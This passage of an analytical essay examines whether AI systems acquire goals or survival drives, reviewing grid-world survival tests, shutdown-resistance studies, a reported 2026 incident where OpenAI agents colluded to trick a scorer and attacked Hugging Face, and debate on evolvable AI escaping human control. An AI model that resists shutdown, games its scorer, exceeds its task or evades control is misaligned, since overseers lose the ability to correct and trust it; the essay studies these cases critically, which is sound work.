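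The theorem is about possible rewards, and developers do not pick rewards at random. They could give an agent the highest reward whenever somebody presses a button without violating the theorem. It also assumes that agents act perfectly, while training produces imperfect ones that may not pursue reward at all. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many imperfect decision-makers, provided that changing some setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. Turner has since warned against treating the original theorem as a forecast about trained systems.

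Within its assumptions, the theorem supports Omohundro's view that a system can come to preserve itself without evolution. The robot needs no new final goal, because it tries to stay on only for the sake of the workshop or the garden. That would support the modest reading of the emergence claim but not the strong one.

### How much one success tells us

Even if training closely resembled evolution, we would still have to ask whether evolution was likely to produce something like us. Its success on Earth is weak evidence that it was. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) compare two possibilities, that intelligence evolves on most planets with life and that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, in which observers can only see outcomes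 that allow them to exist.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake in one of the rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you had been picked at random from the people who exist. Before seeing your number, you should consider heads and tails equally likely. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because those rooms would hold everyone if the coin landed heads but only 1 per cent of people if it landed tails.

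The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours possibilities with more people in them. You then start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, and learning your room number makes them equally likely again. Applied to planets, this assumption gives overwhelming support to the view that intelligence evolves easily, whatever the fossils show. Many people take this as a reason to doubt the assumption. The self-sampling assumption alone gives no support either way until we look at the details of what happened on Earth.

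Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved impressive learning, memory and tool use separately from us. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny worm that lived at least 560 million years ago. Human observers would find intelligence in their own ancestry however unlikely it was to evolve, but that doesn't explain why it also evolved in octopuses, so the steps from simple nervous systems to clever animals were probably not extraordinarily difficult. Shulman and Bostrom caution that nervous systems themselves apparently evolved only once, and that octopus brains may work in a way that could never scale up to human intelligence.

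This evidence is more relevant to intelligence than to agency. The worm presumably already sought food and avoided harm, as bacteria had long before it. In our own history, intelligence developed in creatures that already had goals. Engineers have mostly worked in the opposite order, building capable systems without goals. Human evolution is therefore a good precedent for intelligence changing what an agent wants, but a poor one for intelligence turning something without goals into an agent.

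### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter also noticed that humans appeared rather late in the period during which Earth can support life. He reasoned that if intelligence normally evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. He concluded that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that we exist because one or two very improbable steps happened in time on Earth.

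The mathematics also suggests that our past could include a few such steps, but probably not hundreds. If a planet has to pass n hard steps in order and does so in the time available, the chance that it finished within the first fraction x of that time is about xⁿ. On a recent estimate, Earth has been habitable for 4.4 billion years and has 1.1 billion left, so x = 0.8. With one hard step, 80 per cent of successful planets would finish at least as early as ours. With seven, only 21 per cent would, and with a hundred, almost none.

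In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue that there may have been no improbable “hard steps” on the way to intelligent life. The five common candidates they examine are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which makes it look improbable, but they offer other explanations. A step may have happened more than once, and later extinctions may have erased the other cases. The first success may also have prevented a second by filling the available niche or changing the environment, as when photosynthesis added oxygen to the air and destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

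Mills and colleagues suggest that humans arrived late because Earth wasn't ready for us sooner. People seem to need at least half of today's level of oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 9 per cent of Earth's history. If so, Carter was wrong to treat the planet as a constant background, and intelligence could have evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed it. Mills and colleagues say they have proposed a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not falsified it. Their work removes a reason to think human intelligence was a fluke, which makes the precedent somewhat stronger.

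### The cost of repeating evolution

If intelligence evolves readily, engineers might consider running evolution again on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of all animals' nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. (Their inputs seem to give 10³⁴ for the lower figure.) The fastest supercomputer of the time performed about 10¹⁶. They thought engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, perhaps by selecting directly for intelligence, but they could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or by twenty-five.

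Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used evolution as one of six ways to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her calculation:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals alive at a time × 10⁴ operations a second for each = 10⁴¹ operations

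The animals have, on average, about the computing power of a nematode worm. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's figure is about 200 trillion times as large. She treated it as a soft upper limit and gave it only 10 per cent of the weight in her forecast.

Ahuja and Schmidt collected objections that would raise or lower the figure. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which one critic put at 10⁶⁰ operations for the whole Earth down to its molecules. If Earth was unusually lucky, an engineer might also have to run evolution many times, and one estimate raises the figure by up to six orders of magnitude for this. But evolution is a wasteful way to search, so an engineer might need less computation. Ahuja and Schmidt's own calculation, based on the energy Earth receives from the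 Sun, gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁴⁰.

The language models of 2026 were developed with far less computation than this, mainly because they learned from what people had already written. Cotra's figure is therefore a limit on a route that developers did not take. Human evolution is also a less direct precedent for machine agency as a result, because a model can learn much of what people know without having to survive while learning it, as human ancestors did.

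## Language-model agents that act beyond their instructions

A language model does not have to survive to learn, but it learns mostly from people who had to. Since 2025, researchers have put models into simulated worlds where they can die, and have also left them running without a task. In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI went far beyond their instructions in an incident that was not a planned experiment. In each case, it is fairly clear what the agents did, but much harder to establish why.

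### Four explanations

An agent that does something nobody asked for may be imitating what people, or fictional machines, do in similar situations. It may be pursuing its assigned score by unexpected means, as evolved programs have done for decades. Its task may give it a reason to keep itself running, as Omohundro argued. Or it may have a drive of its own. These explanations differ over what should change the behaviour:

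| Explanation | What should strengthen or weaken the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | How the prompt describes the situation, and how the training text portrays similar ones |
| Pursuit of the assigned score | Whether the behaviour raises the score, or did so in training |
| A reason that follows from the task | Whether the task is finished, and whether someone has said that shutting down takes priority |
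| A drive of its own | Very little: it should appear across unrelated tasks, under neutral wording, and even when it lowers the score |

Imitation and a drive can both explain the same behavior. If a model picked up a habit by imitation and kept to it however the prompt was worded and whatever it lost by doing so, we could reasonably call the habit a drive. Human hunger is a drive even though we can explain how it evolved.

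### A simulated world with death in it

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid and had a language model choose each agent's actions. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay still, and it gained 50 by reaching a square with food. Agents could also send messages, share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or attack another agent and take its energy. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

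Masumori and Ikegami did not give their agents a goal of survival, but their prompts were hardly neutral. In them, they told each agent that it would "die" if its energy ran out and that it could "attack and kill" others. They also listed the agent's descendants and its age in "steps survived", and asked it to describe its thoughts and feelings.

In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In another, the researchers told an agent to collect treasure to the north, but warned that it would have to cross poison and would die soon after stepping on it. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model behaved in a given way.

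| Model | Attacked | Attacked after being told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |

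Masumori and Ikegami call this the first empirical evidence of genuine survival instincts in such agents. But a general survival instinct should appear in both tests, and only GPT-4o behaved as if it had one. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked its neighbour in half the trials but always walked into the poison when told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but usually gave energy away in the other test. The results also don't fit the claim that larger models are more aggressive, since GPT-4.1 never attacked and the smaller Gemini model attacked as often as the larger one.

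The samples also seem to have been very small. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the original prompt and in one of six after the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 per cent of the time.

Avoiding the poison is weak evidence that an agent put its survival above its task, because it also had to survive to collect the treasure. The models that always obeyed got only about half as far north as they did on a safe path, so they probably died on the way. If the task was impossible, an agent lost nothing by turning back.

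Masumori and Ikegami report no comparison with agents that choose actions at random, which weakens the evidence for a drive to reproduce. In a world with plenty of food, agents running on GPT-4o mini multiplied exponentially without any instruction to do so. But reproduction was one of the six actions they had to choose from, so an agent choosing at random would also reproduce once it had enough energy.

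Imitation seems the best explanation for most of this. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models absorbed survival reasoning from human writing. They report that milder wording than "attack and kill" made little difference in preliminary tests, which is some evidence that the phrase did not cause the attacks. A better test would keep the rules the same but replace death with something neutral, such as leaving the grid. The models may also have treated energy as a score, because many games do.

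### Agents with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed the task and the threat. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, which became its input for the next. It could also store memories and message a human operator, who replied but did not suggest things to do.

The agents fell into three groups. In seven runs, they gave themselves a project. One agent running on OpenAI's o3 first reviewed what it knew about how ants find food. It then designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave warning signals, wrote a program to test it, and found four faults in the program by working through it step by step. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One incorrectly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle. In the other seven runs, they wrote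 philosophy about their own nature.

All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider suspects that the first two models had a strong bias towards completing tasks from their training. That would be the assigned score at one remove, since a model that developers have rewarded for finishing tasks may invent one when it has none. He attributes the agents' apparent self-awareness to training on human text. The consistency is a little less striking than it looks, because he set the models' randomness low, which makes repeated runs more alike. (Grok 4 still landed in a different group each time.)

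None of Szeider's agents asked for more abilities, tried to continue beyond its session, or complained about its limits. This is useful evidence because the simulated world also used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, in the same or similar versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy when the prompt described a struggle for survival, but showed no interest in prolonging its existence when the prompt didn't mention one. This pattern fits imitation better than a persistent drive to survive, but it doesn't rule out such a drive, because nothing threatened Szeider's agents and they ran for only ten cycles.

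Szeider gave the agents no specific task, but told them that they were designed for "continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. The o3 agent chose to design an ant algorithm without being asked to, but the prompt required it to choose something.

Asking the models about themselves doesn't help much. Szeider gave each finished run to a different model, presented as that model's own history, and asked it to rate its conscious experience from 1 to 10. Grok 4 gave itself a 1 after its own runs and an average of 9.3 after Claude Sonnet 4's. A model's description of its inner life evidently depends a good deal on the text it is given, and its description of its drives probably does too.

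### Resistance to shutdown

In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research reported that some models working through a list of problems disabled a script that was about to shut them down. Many people took this as a sign that the models wanted to survive. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested whether unclear instructions could explain the behavior instead. When the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority over the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. When told to shut down only after finishing, the models complied perfectly.

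We should expect this if the models resisted because they thought finishing the problems was their main job. This evidence helps distinguish a reason supplied by the task from a drive, but not completely, because a model could have a weak general tendency to keep itself running and still give way to a clear order. To detect such a tendency, researchers would have to give a model chances to keep itself running when no task depended on it and no instruction covered the case.

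Changing a model's training text would similarly test whether such behaviour is imitation. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it had traced self-preserving behaviour in its tests to internet text that portrays AI as wanting to survive, and had trained the behaviour away. If that account is accurate, imitation explains at least some of the best-known cases.

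### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test in which agents had to exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation from the others. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with the research organisation Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

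*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had already found a cheat that worked for every task, but mistakenly thought the automatic scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious. They were therefore mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than looking for the answers.

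METR used an AI system to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined the attack. Each agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
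| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and a model's written reasoning may not be the real cause of its actions. Still, the first figure is so high that some errors would hardly matter. Pursuit of the assigned score explains most of the attack. OpenAI likewise reported, in a passage quoted by Reece (2026), that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they put in more effort.

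Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but they seldom stopped. One carried on after reasoning that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking too. But another agent decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, and one vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought this would manipulate a real person.

The agents' behaviour towards one another is harder to explain by the score. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. Some ended their runs early, or risked failing, so that others could learn about the scorer. METR noticed no free-riding and found explicit trades in only a very small share of the messages. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated until others persuaded it. It concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent called off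 a similar experiment because it might have spoiled the agent's own result.

So self-preservation is a poor explanation of this incident, whether as a drive or as a means to finish the task. Giving up a run is admittedly less drastic for such an agent than dying is for a person, because the run ends anyway once the agent submits its answer. Imitation may explain some of the helpfulness, since the agents wrote about altruism, teams and sacrifice much as people do.

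Training could also have produced it. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If agents that shared information tended to get more help and higher scores, training would have strengthened the habit of sharing, which could have persisted even where it did not raise their scores. The CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level for much the same reason. My explanation of the sharing is conjecture, and the investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the causes in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

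Researchers could also run an experiment in which they tell an agent that its result is final, leave it connected to a simulated message board, and see whether it keeps helping other agents. If it did so across unrelated tasks, and in words that didn't sound like a story about teamwork, the assigned score and imitation would both be less plausible explanations, and we would have good reason to say that the agents had acquired a goal of helping one another.

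### Whether anyone can measure a goal

All these interpretations attribute goals to agents. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system has a goal. They mainly criticize a measure that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it pursues that goal.

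In a simplified version, a mouse passes ten junctions in a maze and turns towards the cheese at nine of them. If we assume it wants the cheese and turns the right way 90 per cent of the time, its exact sequence of turns has a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. If we assume it turns at random, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The sequence is therefore about 40 times as likely if the mouse wants the cheese as it is if the mouse turns at random.

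Rajcic and Søgaard object that the same turns fit many other goals. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, anything yellow, or just not to be hungry. We could go on dividing the possibilities forever, and we can't find out where to stop by measuring. Adding a second mouse makes the calculation much harder, because the best move for each may depend on what it expects the other to do. With hundreds of agents that persuade one another and assign each other work, as in the Hugging Face incident, an exact calculation would be hopeless.

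Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that a goal can take so many internal forms that we shouldn't expect to find it in the parameters. This seems too pessimistic, because the result shows one method failing on the raw parameters of networks that sorted points into two classes, whereas Bush and colleagues found plans in the internal activity of their Sokoban network.

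The usual reply, which Sutton took from Dennett, is that attributing a goal is justified when it helps us predict behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using such measures as practical tools, but they think a measurement shows only how well a system fits our model of it, and that several goals may fit equally well.

I think the reply succeeds when the question is whether an unspecified goal has appeared. We choose which goals to compare, but the system's behavior then determines which one predicts better. If we put the cheese in one arm of the maze and a yellow block in the other, the mouse's choice doesn't depend on what we hoped. Moving the coin in CoinRun and clarifying the shutdown instructions worked in the same way. The objection is stronger against a single number for how goal-directed a system is, since that number depends on which goals someone thought to include.

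### The modest and strong senses of agency

The evidence gives limited support to spontaneous agency in the modest sense, which requires only that a goal nobody specified be the best predictor of what a system does. Anyone who knew that the o3 agent was designing an ant algorithm could predict its next cycle far better than someone who knew only the prompt. At Hugging Face, nobody had asked the agents to study the scorer, but knowing that they had this goal would have been the best way to predict what they did next. These goals were mostly means to an assigned end or responses to an instruction to choose something. The agents' tendency to help one another to their own detriment is the best candidate for a goal that goes beyond these, but nobody has yet tested whether it lasts.

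The survival experiments add less than the papers reporting them claim. They show that models can act as if they wanted to live when a prompt invites it, which matters for safety whatever the explanation. But the behaviour varied from test to test, and models stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions were clearer.

Agency in the strong sense also requires that the goals be the system's own, and none of these cases shows that. An agent's energy in the simulated world was a number that Masumori and Ikegami tracked, and the model behind the agent lost nothing when that number reached zero. The agents at OpenAI did not have to keep themselves running either. This evidence is compatible with the philosopher Maarten Boudry's view that AI systems have no interests, but it can't prove him right.

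Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *Artificial Id* that present agents depend on people for their objectives and stopping rules, and that they need to be built with an internal drive that adapts to what happens to them. As a first step, he simulated a body moving around a dish, controlled by a program with only 20 adjustable numbers. Each program had a limited lifetime, which ran down 20 times more slowly near food. When it expired, a mutated copy of one of the surviving programs took over the body. The programs received no reward and no instruction to find food, yet in one version the share of time spent near food rose from about 3 per cent to between 68 and 86 per cent.

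Behaviour that looks purposeful can develop just because some controllers last longer than others. But Shkolnikov had decided that food would make them last longer, and his computer did everything needed to keep them running. He has not yet connected such a drive to a language model.

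## Evolvable AI: selection among copies outside human control

Some researchers expect selection to shape AI as a whole, as it shaped Shkolnikov's programs. Companies and users keep some systems and drop others, developers copy and modify the ones that do well, and software may one day do the copying itself. If systems that people found hard to switch off spread the most, AI could come to behave as if it wanted to survive. This could happen without any developer intending it, and without a model working out, as Omohundro's chess robot does, that survival helps it reach a goal.

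### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known version of this idea comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and unequal rates of spread. None of these requires genes or living matter. AI agents already differ in their abilities and instructions, new models resemble old ones because developers reuse designs and data, and people adopt some systems far more widely than others.

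Web browsers meet the conditions too. Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Chrome. Hendrycks's argument that selection makes AI dangerous also needs the premise that selection tends to favour selfishness. By selfishness he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. For example, male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, and a lion that spared every cub would leave fewer descendants because the mothers would take longer to be ready to mate.

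Hendrycks expects something similar from commercial competition. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options and will usually do better. Or suppose an office uses two AI systems, one it can easily turn off and one its daily work depends on. The office is more likely to turn off the first, so over time more of the surviving systems will be hard to turn off. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because less careful ones will take its customers. Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. He thinks global coordination could limit the competition, and he also suggests constraints on what agents may do and institutions that reward cooperation.

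The office example is his strongest because it doesn't require the machine to be cunning. It also shows that such selection is weak evidence that a machine wants anything. Banks still run decades-old programs because replacing them is risky and expensive, but nobody thinks those programs want to survive.

### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose that 1 per cent of a large population of AI agents have some trait, and that each of them leaves 10 per cent more copies per round than an ordinary agent. The ratio of agents with the trait to agents without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round:

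ratio after t rounds = (1/99) × 1.1ᵗ

The trait reaches half the population in about 49 rounds and passes 99 per cent in about 97. Hendrycks emphasises that AI generations could be very short. Ninety-seven rounds take about four days if each lasts an hour, but nearly a century if each is a yearly release of new models.

Now suppose people remove a fraction r of the copies with the trait each round and leave the others alone. The factor becomes 1.1 × (1 − r).

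| Share of the trait's copies that people remove each round | Factor per round | What happens to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | Passes 99% in 97 rounds |
| 5% | 1.045 | Passes 99% in 209 rounds |
| 1 in 11 (about 9.1%) | 1.00 | Stays at 1% |
| 20% | 0.88 | Falls below 0.1% in 19 rounds |

People can stop the trait without catching every copy that has it, but they need to identify those copies and remove more than one in eleven of them each round. Deleting agents at random doesn't help, because it affects agents with and without the trait equally. Retraining works about as well as deletion. If it removes the trait from a tenth of the new copies, the factor is roughly 0.99 and the trait slowly disappears.

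The calculation assumes a lasting advantage, although competitors and defenders would respond. The figures would also be the same whether the extra 10 per cent came from being hard to delete, giving better answers or being polite. So we can infer from Lewontin's conditions that some traits will spread, but we can't tell which ones until we know why some systems leave more copies than others.

### Breeders and ecosystems

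In April 2026 the argument appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), in a paper titled *Evolvable AI*. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote it with Luc Steels, an AI researcher, and Eörs Szathmáry, a biologist known for his work on major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of many-celled organisms. *Evolvable AI* defines its subject as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve in Darwin's sense.

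They distinguish two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, people set the standard of success and decide which systems reproduce, as the users and engineers of AlphaEvolve do. In an ecosystem scenario, selection comes from an open environment and nobody controls reproduction. Tierra is a small example, though its programs could not leave the simulator.

Müller and his co-authors think some current methods, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Maarten Boudry, the philosopher who holds that AI systems have no interests, disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and he is right about this example. As he points out, people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

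An evolving AI could change much faster than an organism. It could pass on what it had learned and design improvements instead of waiting for lucky mutations, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria, which can acquire drug resistance by taking up genes from quite different bacteria. A language model might likewise predict which function it needed in order to replicate, then find the code and add it.

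### Why control might weaken

Müller and his co-authors give two reasons why people might lose control of such systems. One is that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. An organism doesn't need to be intelligent to escape. Centuries of hand weeding in Asian rice fields have left a barnyard grass that looks very like young rice, because farmers pulled up the plants they could recognise.

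They conclude that control has to be complete, but whether it does depends on how many chances the copies have to escape. Take 100 copies with the trait in the example above. If people remove 20 per cent of the copies in each round, the line will make about 917 more copies before it dies out, compared with about 244 if they remove 50 per cent. Suppose one new copy in a thousand happens to have a change that hides it from the people searching. The expected number of escapes is then about 0.9 with weak control and 0.24 with strong control. Strong control gives an escaped copy a bigger advantage over its relatives, but it also makes escape less likely. Bacteria nearly always escape control because there are billions of them. A few hundred large AI systems would have far fewer chances, unless they could design their own escape.

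The other reason is that developers select AI for the same ability that makes it hard to control. Breeding cows for more milk doesn't help them outwit a farmer, but breeding AI for intelligence may help it deceive its developers. More capable systems might evade more of the searches. If the share that people remove in the table fell from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, a trait that had been disappearing would start to spread.

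Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But chess programs can only choose moves, so their history is weak evidence about agents that write code and use the internet. His better argument is that the ability to escape is separate from any inclination to do so. Selecting for capability increases the ability, but the inclination has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from training, a user's instructions or earlier selection among copies that had escaped.

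An evolving system could be dangerous without matching human intelligence. The rabies virus, which cannot think, manipulates the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of robots that reproduce, argues that animal-level intelligence could be enough to do serious harm, especially if the robots worked together as ants do.

### Whether AI is domesticated

Boudry and another philosopher, Simon Friederich, had already answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Wolves and cocker spaniels both came from variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. Spaniels differ from wolves because people chose which dogs would breed, and often killed those that attacked people. Hendrycks's conditions cover both directed and undirected selection, but his prediction of selfishness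 fits only the undirected kind.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that test, since most choose their own mates. Current AI systems are fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. Friederich and Boudry expect those people to prefer helpful and obedient systems and to remove any that show signs of selfishness.

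They accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous. An army could select for lethal systems, much as some breeders selected for vicious dogs, but the aggression would serve the army's purposes. They also argue that competition need not make technology more dangerous. Aviation became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safe flights, regulators demanded them, and a serious accident could ruin a company. They acknowledge that AI has many more uses than an aeroplane and is harder for its makers to understand, so regulators may find that success harder to repeat.

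Müller and his co-authors object that this picture assumes somebody is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public. A developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for skill at attacking computers. Boudry answers that selection by many different people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central plan, and dog owners with different tastes produced very different dogs, so scattered control may even make one dominant, selfish type less likely.

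This seems right where users' tastes differ, but nearly all users exert some of the same pressures. Most will keep a system they find hard to do without, whatever else they want from it. So Hendrycks's office example still holds. It describes selection that no one intends, among systems whose reproduction people fully control.

### Whether a deceptive model has anything to gain

Boudry published a short version of his objections in PNAS in July 2026 as "Domesticated, not feral". The three original authors replied, and he answered them in *What Does AI Want?* The most philosophical part of the exchange is about deception.

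Some moths have wing patterns that fool predators. A moth doesn't know this, but its genes leave more copies when the trick works, and Boudry thinks this feedback is enough to say that the genes have an interest in the deception. He sees no comparable feedback in a language model, because once developers have released it, its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He concludes that the model's apparent lies only look like deception, just as its declarations of love only look like love.

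Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, say that deception gives a system leverage over people, however the deception arose. The system could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate. This is a fair answer about safety, since a lie that gets an agent a password has the same effect whether or not an interest motivates it. But it doesn't show that the agent has an interest, which was Boudry's question.

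His premise is also weaker for training than for a single conversation. Hendrycks pointed out that people can reward only what seems right to them, so training may favour telling them what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update of GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became excessively flattering. Pleasing users had apparently strengthened the tendency to flatter, which resembles the feedback behind the moth's wings. But OpenAI noticed and withdrew the update within days, as Friederich and Boudry would expect. A tendency can spread because it succeeds, even if no agent wants it to, and nothing suggests that the model as a whole stood to gain from flattery.

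All the participants agree that if AI systems reproduced without human help and competed for computing time over many generations, selection could give them drives to preserve themselves. Such a drive could satisfy even a fairly strong account of agency, because a lineage that failed to obtain computing time really would die out. It would still fall short of Jaeger's standard, since people would make the chips and supply the electricity.

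### Rare failures and precaution

The reply also argues that breeding AI is risky in itself. As systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their behaviour without fully understanding what produces it. Tests of behaviour can miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks on average, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Over 100 million tasks in use, the model would cause about 1,000 disasters.

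Boudry accepts that developers may have to rely on behaviour, but says that breeders always did. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. *The Selfish Machine* notes that this sometimes went badly, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. The comparison also leaves out scale. A badly bred dog can hurt only the people near it, but if a model has a hidden flaw, so does every copy, and millions of people may be using it.

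Müller and his co-authors also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying affordable protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry thinks the principle counts the risks of a technology and ignores the harm of going without it. He cites opposition to nuclear power, which kept people burning fossil fuels, and to Golden Rice, a crop designed to prevent vitamin A deficiency. His examples are good reasons to weigh both kinds of harm, but they don't settle this case, because a ban on self-replicating AI agents, which Boudry himself supports, would give up very little that anybody wants.

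So the two sides mainly disagree about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues argue that it is near, citing preprints which report that AI systems have copied themselves in tests, in some cases without an explicit instruction or authorisation. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that self-copying would make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry thinks AI will probably go feral at some point, by accident or through someone's malice, but he does not think current methods have brought us close to that.

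"Feral" may be a better word than "wild". A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. An escaped AI would also start with the traits its developers had trained into it. How long those traits lasted would depend on whether obedience helped or hindered its copying.

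### What computer viruses show

Computer viruses and worms have been copying themselves without permission since the 1980s, which a comment on Boudry's site describes as a decades-long natural experiment. They have done great harm (the NotPetya attack of 2017 cost about $10 billion, by a White House estimate) but have not taken over the internet or become intelligent. Defenders find each new virus, update their software and limit its spread. Boudry expects feral AI to lead to a similar arms race, with well-behaved AI systems hunting the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

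This is good evidence that copying alone does not lead to intelligence, as the random-code experiments also suggest, but it is weaker evidence about AI. *The Selfish Machine* says that most computer viruses lack any source of variation, so they reproduce without evolving. Some alter their own code, but usually only to disguise it without changing what it does. People write the real improvements. Random changes to a virus, as to most code, will nearly always break it.

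A language model could remove that obstacle, as one did for AlphaEvolve, so a self-copying agent might evolve where a virus can't. But the agent's copies would be harder to hide. A virus may be only a few thousand bytes long, while a capable model takes up many gigabytes and needs expensive processors, and somebody would notice the cost. An agent could avoid this by copying only its instructions and notes and paying a company to use its model, but the company could then cut it off.

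### How much of the process exists today

Evolution outside human control requires variation that copies inherit, reproduction without people, and selection that nobody chose. Each of these exists somewhere:

| System | Do copies inherit variations? | Does it reproduce without people? | Is there selection that nobody chose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's successive models | Yes | No | Some, through the market |
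| Public models that users modify | Yes | No | Some, through many separate choices |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Only inside its designers' program | Only through faults in the tests |
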